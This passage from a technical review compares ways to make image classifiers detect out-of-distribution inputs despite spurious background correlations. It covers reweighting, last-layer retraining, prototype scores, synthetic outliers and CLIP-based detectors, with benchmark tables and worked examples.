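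Later versions relax different parts of the method. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (2024) lets the new classifier use features from every layer, in case the last layer has lost useful information. *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023) replaces the balanced set with held-out images from the training distribution and weights them automatically, so it can work without group labels. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) also describes a version that balances only the classes.

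Recent comparisons do not agree on a single best remedy. On Delzer and Bender's small image datasets, methods based on explaining the classifier's decisions generally did better than group DRO and DFR. The most consistent was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which adds training images that a generator has minimally altered to change the classifier's answer. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) used a toolkit of nineteen algorithms to compare methods for text classification, and found that removing the correlation from the training data remained a strong baseline. The amount of data may explain the difference, since rebalancing needs enough minority examples to represent their groups. Both comparisons measured only classification, not out-of-distribution detection.

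### What a new last layer could do for detection

None of these studies of last-layer retraining tested OOD detection, so its effect there has to be inferred. Feature-based scores should not change, because retraining the last layer leaves the features r(x) the same. The Mahalanobis distance, for example, stays the same provided the detector estimates its means and covariance from the same images. A detector that uses it would still fail to flag a boat whose features resemble a bird's.

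Output-based scores could change considerably. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the logits for a Waterbirds image are close to the sum of those for the bird alone and the background alone. Suppose the bird contributes 4 to the logit difference in favour of the correct class, and the background contributes 3 in favour of its usual class. A bird on an unusual background then has a difference of 1 and a confidence of 0.73, while an empty lake has a difference of 3 and a confidence of 0.95. If a new last layer reduces the background's contribution to 0.5 without changing the features, the bird's confidence rises to 0.97 and the lake's falls to 0.62, so MSP now ranks them correctly.

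Zhang and Ranganath's results make this more plausible. Reweighting left almost as much background information in the features as ERM did. Much of reweighting's benefit for MSP may therefore already come from the last layer. If so, DFR could give a similar gain without retraining the rest of the network. However, energy would lose its advantage over MSP on tasks like CelebA, because a standard two-class logistic regression has only one logit.

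### Estimating the weights from corrupted images

If nobody has recorded the backgrounds, some other source of knowledge has to replace those records. Puli, Joshi and colleagues (2022), in *Nuisances via Negativa*, prove that images and labels alone are not enough. For any learning algorithm, they can construct a family of distributions where the ideal reweighted predictor is always 90% accurate but the algorithm does no better than chance on at least one distribution. This is possible because the same training data can fit two tasks with opposite requirements. Photographs of waterbirds on water could come from a task about birds, where the water is a nuisance, or from a task about scenery, where the bird is the nuisance.

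Their solution relies on knowing where the semantic features are. Bird photographs usually show the bird near the centre, so a developer can cover the centre and train a model to predict the bird type from what remains. If no part of the bird is visible, any accuracy above chance must come from the background. The developer then uses the model's probability for the correct label as an estimate of p(y|z) in the weight formula.

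Puli and colleagues tested several such corruptions on a class-balanced version of Waterbirds, with ρ = 0.9 in training and the correlation reversed in the test set. Each accuracy is a mean over ten seeds.

| Source of p(y\|z) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| True background labels | 87.2% |
| Image with the centre masked | 86.9% |
| Image cut into small patches and shuffled | 86.9% |
| Image without its brightest pixels | 86.9% |
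| Image without its lowest frequencies | 83.5% |
| Image with random noise | 82.0% |
| Random crop | 73.7% |
| No weights (ERM) | 68.0% |

The best mask covered a square 196 pixels wide in an image 224 pixels wide. The 14-pixel border left on each side was enough to replace the background labels. Random crops did much worse, probably because they often leave the bird visible. The model can then predict the label from the bird itself, and the weights penalise the feature that the classifier should use.

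On chest X-rays, where the task was to recognise an enlarged heart and the hospital was the nuisance variable, the masked version reached 78.7%, compared with 81.7% with hospital labels and 65.3% with ERM.

Errors in the estimated probabilities matter more for some images than for others. Puli and colleagues show that the total difference between the ideal weighted distribution and the estimated one is at most

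$$\lVert p_\perp - p_T \rVert_1 \le m\,\epsilon$$

where ε is the root-mean-square error in the estimated probabilities and m bounds the typical size of their inverses. The inverses are largest for minority images. With equally common classes, underestimating a probability of 0.1 as 0.05 doubles an image's weight from 5 to 10, while underestimating 0.9 as 0.85 raises it only from 0.56 to 0.59.

Zhang and Ranganath tested border-based weights for OOD detection. On Waterbirds, they trained a second ResNet-18 for 20 epochs to predict the bird type from the outer border of each image. At both ρ = 0.7 and ρ = 0.9, the resulting classifiers detected empty landscapes about as well as those trained with true background labels. This held for MSP with reweighting and for the Mahalanobis distance with the independence penalty. Accuracy on known birds was also similar. They plot these results without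 listing the values, so small differences are hard to rule out.

### Inferring groups from errors or features

JTT relies on a different assumption, that an ERM classifier misclassifies images because it follows the nuisance. It trains a first classifier, gives more weight to the images this classifier got wrong, and trains again. When Puli and colleagues replaced the first classifier with one trained on shuffled patches, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 86.5% to 89.0%, which suggests that JTT's usual way of identifying minority-group images can be improved.

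The assumption can fail badly. In Zhang and Ranganath's Colored MNIST at ρ = 0.7, ERM mostly follows the digit, so most of its errors are on the quarter of images whose label contradicts the digit. If a classifier followed the digit exactly, giving its errors three times the normal weight would make the digit useless for predicting the label, and a larger weight would make the digit misleading.

A fully trained network no longer makes errors on its training set, so Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, looks instead for memorised images, for which the network's answers should change more easily when the image is altered. Blurring the Waterbirds training images changed the network's answer for about 70% of the minority images, but for only 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. Kumar treated the images whose answers changed as a separate group within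 each class and retrained with all four inferred groups equally represented. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using the true groups. This was a single run on one dataset, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

In *Class-Conditional Distribution Balancing for Group Robust Classification*, Zhao, Li and Zhang (2025) infer weights without dividing the images into groups. They first train a network on part of the data in a way that encourages its features to describe the background. They then choose weights within each class so that the mean and covariance of these features match those of the whole dataset. If most waterbirds appear on water, for instance, the few on land need larger weights to bring the class closer to the overall average. A new classifier trained with these weights reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.5% on Waterbirds and 85.3% on CelebA, compared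 with 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO with true group labels.

JTT, Kumar's method and Zhao and colleagues' method have evidence only from classification, as does last-layer retraining. The direct detection tests cover reweighting, undersampling and border-based weights, and all of them come from Zhang and Ranganath. (The errors of a first classifier can also help detection in another way, since Zohrabi and colleagues use them to build extra prototypes for a distance score.)

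Good worst-group accuracy may not mean good detection, because inferred groups can leave much of the correlation in place. Kumar's method flags about 39 waterbirds on land and 37 on water, and almost all the waterbirds it doesn't flag are on water. If the flagged and unflagged sets get equal total weight, about 73% of the weighted waterbirds are still on water, and about 82% of the weighted landbirds are still on land. Zhao and colleagues report that minority images received roughly ten times the weight of majority images, but balancing the backgrounds within each class of the original Waterbirds takes a ratio of about 19. A ratio of ten leaves about 65% of each class, by weight, on its usual background.

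In the earlier worked example, a correlation of that size ruined detection without lowering accuracy. A correlation that remains in a trained network could likewise make an empty lake look familiar after most of the classification errors have gone. Testing this would take little work, because both methods produce ordinary classifiers that a researcher can run on images of empty landscapes without modification.

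## Detection without reweighting: frozen features, synthetic outliers and vision-language models

Several newer detection methods leave the correlation in the training data. Some take their features from a network that was not trained on the biased data, while others train the classifier on background images that contain no object. On Waterbirds, their scores are well above those Zhang and Ranganath reported for reweighting, but none of the studies below tested a reweighted classifier alongside its own method.

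### Prototypes from a frozen network

SPROD, which Zohrabi and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, uses the features of a pretrained network without training it further. It represents each class by a few average feature vectors, called prototypes. It needs class labels to build them, but no group labels. There are three stages:

1. Scale every training image's feature vector to length one, then average the vectors in each class. This gives one prototype per class.
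2. Classify the training images by their nearest prototype. Split each class into the images that this rule gets right and those that it assigns to each wrong class, and average each part separately.
3. Reassign every image to the nearest of its own class's new prototypes, then average again.

With z(x) for the scaled features of a new input and P for the final set of prototypes, the detection score is

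$$S(x) = -\min_{p \in P} \lVert z(x) - p \rVert$$

Like JTT, the second stage assumes that images are misclassified because they share a nuisance with the wrong class. The first prototypes classify a duck in a wood as a landbird, so its image helps form a separate prototype for waterbirds mistaken for landbirds. The third stage is for minority images that the first prototypes happened to classify correctly. The bird task has at most four prototypes, ideally one for each group.

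To see why this helps, suppose the network has only two features, and ignore the scaling to length one. The first feature is 1 for waterbirds, −1 for landbirds and 0 if there is no bird. The second is 2 for a water background and −2 for a land background. At ρ = 0.9, the average waterbird is at (1, 1.6) and the average landbird at (−1, −1.6).

| Input | Features | Distance after stage 1 | Distance after stage 3 |
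|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | (1, 2) | 0.40 | 0 |
| Waterbird on land | (1, −2) | 2.04 | 0 |
| Empty lake | (0, 2) | 1.08 | 1 |

After the first stage, the lake looks more familiar than the waterbird on land, which is closest to the landbird prototype. The same pattern holds for landbirds, so AUROC on a balanced test set is 50%. Once each group has its own prototype, every bird is closer to a prototype than the lake is, and AUROC is 100%.

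The final prototypes still describe the background, whereas the independence penalty tries to remove it from the features. A familiar background adds nothing to the distance, so the score depends on the bird's absence. The drawback is that a known bird in a new place, such as a duck indoors, would also be far from all four prototypes. SPROD separated unrelated images almost perfectly from the known classes on all five datasets in the study, but the study did not test whether it would also reject images like the indoor duck.

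### Results on five datasets

Zohrabi and colleagues compared SPROD with 11 other methods, all using a frozen ResNet-50 in the main experiment. Besides Waterbirds and CelebA, they used three datasets that had not featured in the founding studies:

- UrbanCars contains city and country cars, each pasted onto a background next to a second object. Both the background and the object match the type of car in 95% of the training images. The OOD images show a background and an object with no car.
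- Animals MetaCoCo contains real photographs of 26 kinds of animal in eight settings, such as grass, snow and water. Each round of the test holds out two kinds of animal as unknown classes.
- Spurious ImageNet contains real photographs of things that networks confuse with one of 100 ImageNet classes, such as a bird feeder without a hummingbird.

The table gives AUROC on shared-nuisance inputs. The average also includes CelebA, where every method was close to chance or below it.

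| Method | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | Animals MetaCoCo | Spurious ImageNet | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 62.3% | 38.5% | 79.7% | 83.1% | 61.9% |
| Energy | 62.0% | 38.4% | 79.9% | 80.6% | 61.3% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 90.2% | 91.8% | 62.9% | 58.4% | 72.2% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 98.6% | 91.1% | 79.7% | 77.4% | 80.3% |
| SPROD | 98.8% | 97.4% | 82.1% | 85.3% | 85.0% |

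UrbanCars was particularly hard for MSP, perhaps because the two nuisances reinforce each other. Each one alone gives odds of 19 to 1 for "city car", so a city background with a city object gives odds of 361 to 1 even when the image contains no car. A real car on a mismatched background would get much lower confidence.

SPROD's main advantage is its consistency. It beat the best rival by only 0.2 points on Waterbirds and Animals MetaCoCo and 0.1 on Spurious ImageNet, but that rival was a different method each time. Nearest-neighbour distance nearly matched SPROD on Waterbirds but fell behind on the other datasets. Across ten pretrained networks, SPROD averaged 86.1% and nearest-neighbour distance 80.7%. SPROD also has no settings to tune, whereas nearest-neighbour detection depends on how many neighbours it uses.

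Grouping by errors contributed less than the choice of a prototype-based score. Zohrabi and colleagues also tried finding the same number of prototypes with K-means clustering, which groups images by their features and ignores classification errors. This version's average AUROC was 84.2%, less than a point below the full method's. The single prototype per class from the first stage was also competitive on Waterbirds at ρ = 0.5, but the full method performed better at ρ = 0.9.

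### Fine-tuning and softmax

Both founding studies fine-tuned pretrained networks for birds and faces, that is, trained them further on the new task. Zohrabi and colleagues tested how fine-tuning affects detection on Waterbirds, using ResNet-50 and ResNet-18 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.9. Fine-tuning generally made empty landscapes harder to detect, especially with feature-based scores.

This fits the earlier observation that training can discard features that don't help separate the known classes. A general-purpose network has to recognise many kinds of object, so it is more likely to keep the features that distinguish a bird from an empty lake. The decline at ρ = 0.5 also suggests that the loss does not depend entirely on the spurious correlation, in which case reweighting would not prevent it.

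Frozen features probably work better when the pretraining data resemble the data in the new task. Networks such as ResNet-50 are usually pretrained on ImageNet, which includes dozens of bird species. The same features did poorly on images of bald men and might also do poorly on medical scans. Waterbirds was the only dataset on which the study measured the effect of fine-tuning.

A second experiment kept the features and prototypes the same and changed only the score. One version used the distance to the nearest prototype, and the other applied a softmax to the negative distances. The softmax version was much worse on two-class datasets and somewhat worse on those with many classes.

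As with logits, the softmax keeps only the differences between distances. Suppose a bird lies 0.5 from one prototype and 0.7 from another, while an unknown object lies 1.0 and 1.3 away. The distances correctly rank the bird as more familiar, but the softmax gives the object higher confidence (0.57, compared with 0.55 for the bird) because its two distances differ more. With 100 classes, an unknown object gets high confidence only if it is clearly closer to one prototype than to all the others, which is probably less common. This may also be why MSP did about as well as the distance-based methods on the two datasets with many classes.

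### What the results mean for reweighting

On Waterbirds, replacing MSP with nearest-neighbour distance on the same frozen features raised AUROC by 36 points, while reweighting raised it by less than five in Zhang and Ranganath's main comparison. The choice of features and detection score can therefore matter far more than training weights, although the two studies used different networks, correlation strengths and versions of the dataset. The frozen-feature study also started from a much lower AUROC, which left more room to improve.

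The SPROD paper includes only one reweighted baseline, in a supplementary table. Zohrabi and colleagues report an AUROC below 90% for Zhang and Ranganath's method with the Mahalanobis distance and 98.3% for SPROD, both with ResNet-18. They took the first figure from Zhang and Ranganath's plots and did not rerun the method.

That comparison changes both the score and the training. With the ordinary Mahalanobis distance, a frozen ResNet-18 had an AUROC of 74.4% at ρ = 0.9. A reweighted network could beat that and still be below 90%, so SPROD's lead may come more from its prototypes than from its frozen features.

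The prototypes can also be reweighted. In the two-feature example, weighting each class so that both backgrounds count equally moves the class averages to (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Every bird is then 2 from its prototype, and the lake is 2.24 away. The lake is correctly farther away, but only by 0.24, compared with 1 for separate group prototypes, so small variations in the background could easily reverse the order. Group labels may therefore be more useful for building separate prototypes than for computing weights, at least when the features describe the background in detail.

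A fair test would compare three versions of one network on the same images: frozen, fine-tuned with ERM, and fine-tuned with reweighting. Scoring each with MSP, the Mahalanobis distance and SPROD would separate the effects of fine-tuning, reweighting and the choice of score.

### Training on synthetic outliers

Outlier exposure trains a classifier to be uncertain about images from outside its classes. Suitable images are difficult to collect, so Regmi (2024) makes them from the training set in *Going Beyond Conventional OOD Detection* (later retitled *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data*). The method, ASCOOD, is meant to destroy the bird in a photograph and keep the background.

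To find the bird without a mask, ASCOOD calculates how strongly each pixel affects the logit of the correct class. This is the gradient

$$G = \frac{\partial f_y(x)}{\partial x}$$

It keeps the largest values, sets the rest to zero to get $G_{\text{inv}}$, and adds a large multiple of the result to the image:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, G_{\text{inv}}$$

A small step in this direction would raise the classifier's confidence in the correct class. A large one also ruins the shape of the bird, which leaves a difficult outlier that still looks like the class to the network. The classifier then trains on both images with the loss

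$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(y \mid x) \;+\; \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x')\,\big\|\,U\big)$$

where U gives every class the same probability and λ sets the weight of the second term. If the classifier is 90% sure that a ruined bird on a lake is a waterbird, that term is 0.37 before weighting. At 50%, it is zero. ASCOOD also rescales each image's features to have a fixed length, which limits how confident the classifier can become.

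Reweighting has no such term, so it may not stop a classifier from relying on the background when an image contains no bird. Training on synthetic outliers penalises this reliance directly and doesn't require group labels.

Regmi compared ASCOOD with 29 other methods across the study's benchmarks. The table shows results on shared-nuisance inputs for ASCOOD and the competing methods with the lowest FPR95 on each task.

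| Method | FPR95, Waterbirds | AUROC, Waterbirds | FPR95, CelebA | AUROC, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 60.4% | 77.2% | 56.0% | 82.5% |
| Relation | 31.7% | 88.4% | 62.2% | 81.8% |
| CIDER | 49.3% | 84.6% | 50.4% | 85.4% |
| ASCOOD | 11.4% | 97.5% | 42.6% | 86.5% |

The gain on Waterbirds is far larger than the variation between runs. On CelebA, the lead over CIDER is only about one point of AUROC. Classification accuracy fell by less than 0.2 points on both tasks. Detection of new-nuisance inputs on Waterbirds also improved, with FPR95 falling from 50.9% with MSP to 10.0%.

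Empty landscapes are a favourable test for ASCOOD, because a photograph with its bird destroyed already resembles an empty landscape. ASCOOD gained less when the unknown objects resembled the known ones. On a task with unfamiliar types of aircraft, its AUROC was 89.8%, against 86.8% for the best competing method, and it misclassified 48% of the unknown aircraft as known.

Regmi also tried ordinary outlier exposure with real photographs of cars. It reached an AUROC of 92.6% on Waterbirds but only 70.2% on CelebA, where MSP did better without any outliers. Photographs of cars probably do little to help a classifier flag a face without hair. The comparison with ASCOOD doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of outliers, though, because ASCOOD also rescales the features.

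ASCOOD has a weakness when the spurious correlation is strong. It locates the bird by identifying the pixels the classifier uses, and a biased classifier may use the lake. ASCOOD would then corrupt the lake, leave the bird intact, and train the classifier to be unsure about a real waterbird. The published examples, from late in training, show altered birds, and the good results suggest that this was not a serious problem on Waterbirds. Testing at increasing values of ρ would show when the problem becomes serious.

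The CelebA results also complicate the case for frozen features. MSP had an AUROC of 82.5% in Regmi's experiments, which trained the networks on faces, but only 46.0% with the frozen ResNet-50. The setups differ in other ways too, but training on the task may be worthwhile when pretrained features describe it poorly.

### Vision-language models

CLIP is a pretrained model that places images and text in a shared feature space, so a photograph lies close to a description of its contents. Detectors based on such models typically compare an image with text prompts (*An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection*, 2025). For example, maximum concept matching (MCM) compares the image with a short description of each known class, applies a softmax to the similarities and takes the largest value.

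MCM needs only the class names and never uses the Waterbirds training set, so it can't learn that set's correlation between birds and backgrounds. Zohrabi and colleagues cite three papers that tested MCM on Waterbirds with the same CLIP model and reported AUROCs of 90.3%, 93.3% and 98.4%. Since results for one method differ by eight points, ranking methods across papers is unreliable. SPROD reached 99.0% with CLIP's image features, matching the best text-based detector in Zohrabi and colleagues' supplementary table.

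But CLIP can bring its own correlations from pretraining. Xu, Xiang and Liang (2025) found in *Overcoming Shortcut Problem in VLM for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* that CLIP often mistakes a background for one of the known objects. To measure this, they built ImageNet-Bg, a test set of 48,285 images, by removing the objects from ImageNet's validation photographs and filling the gaps with matching scenery.

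Most methods that adapt CLIP to the known classes did worse on these images than MCM and a related method, which require no training. Xu and colleagues suggest that extensive tuning can reintroduce shortcuts. This resembles the fine-tuning result on Waterbirds, although the models and the kind of tuning differ.

Some ImageNet-Bg images still show part of the object, and others look unnatural. The supplement to the same paper describes a filtered set of 24,863 cleaner images. The filter relies on CLIP's responses, so it also removes some good images that trigger the shortcut. Results on the filtered set may therefore understate the problem, and the authors recommend using both the full and filtered sets.

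Their remedy, OSPCoOp, uses backgrounds as outliers. A segmentation model finds the object in each training photograph, and a second model paints over it with scenery. OSPCoOp then adjusts the text prompts so that CLIP still recognises the original photographs but no longer matches the backgrounds to any class. It also uses the object masks to decide which regions of a photograph to disregard.

With 16 training images per class, OSPCoOp had an average AUROC of 94.8% and an FPR95 of 25.1% on four standard OOD sets. Background outliers accounted for most of the benefit. In the supplement's ablation, adding them reduced average FPR95 from 32.5% to 24.8%. On the two sets of scene photographs, FPR95 fell from 28% to 17% and from 35% to 26%. Training took about 50% longer than for LoCoOp, an earlier method of the same kind, but detection was no slower. These experiments did not vary the strength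 of a spurious correlation, so they do not show how well OSPCoOp would work on data like Waterbirds at ρ = 0.9.

*Background Prompt for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) divides earlier methods that adapt CLIP with a few labelled images into two families. One learns prompts for what an image does not show, and the other separates foreground from background. LoCoOp belongs to the second family and needs no segmentation model. It compares each patch of a training image with all the class names, and treats the patch as background if the correct class is not among the κ best matches. With B for the set of background patches, $p_j$ for the class probabilities of patch j and H for entropy, it adds the loss

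$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ood}} = -\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{j \in B} H(p_j)$$

The loss is lowest when every background patch matches all classes equally well. *Enhancing Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection via the Refinement of Foreground and Background* (2026) criticizes the loss for counting all patches equally, although some contribute more to training than others. *Background Prompt for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* points out that another method easily picks the wrong patches because it uses a fixed cut-off for every image. The amount of background varies between images, depending, for example, on how much of the frame a bird fills.

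A detector can also suppress the background without using outliers. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* uses a language model to list the visible parts of each class, then finds those parts in the image, blurs everything else and checks how well each part matches its description. The match scores should be as independent as possible. If a lake raises the scores for both "beak" and "webbed feet", the two scores provide less evidence than they seem to, and the paper derives conditions under which this raises the false positive rate. According to the paper, artificial outliers can also backfire if they lie among the known classes in feature space.

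### What each method requires

| Method | Group labels | Outliers | Other models | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | yes, or a way to estimate them | none | optional pretrained network | whole network |
| SPROD | none | none | pretrained network | none |
| ASCOOD | none | made from training images | none required | whole network |
| MCM | none | none | CLIP | none |
| OSPCoOp | none | made from training images | CLIP, segmentation and inpainting models | text prompts only |

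Methods that don't use group labels depend on other assumptions. ASCOOD and OSPCoOp work best when the object and the nuisance occupy different pixels, as they do in Waterbirds but not in CelebA. SPROD and MCM depend on a pretrained model whose features cover both the known classes and possible unfamiliar inputs.

Chest X-rays from several hospitals could violate all of these assumptions. Differences between scanners can affect the whole image, so there is no background to cut out, and a model pretrained on everyday photographs may have few useful features for a scan. But the records usually show which hospital took each image, so the group labels required for reweighting may take almost no work to obtain.
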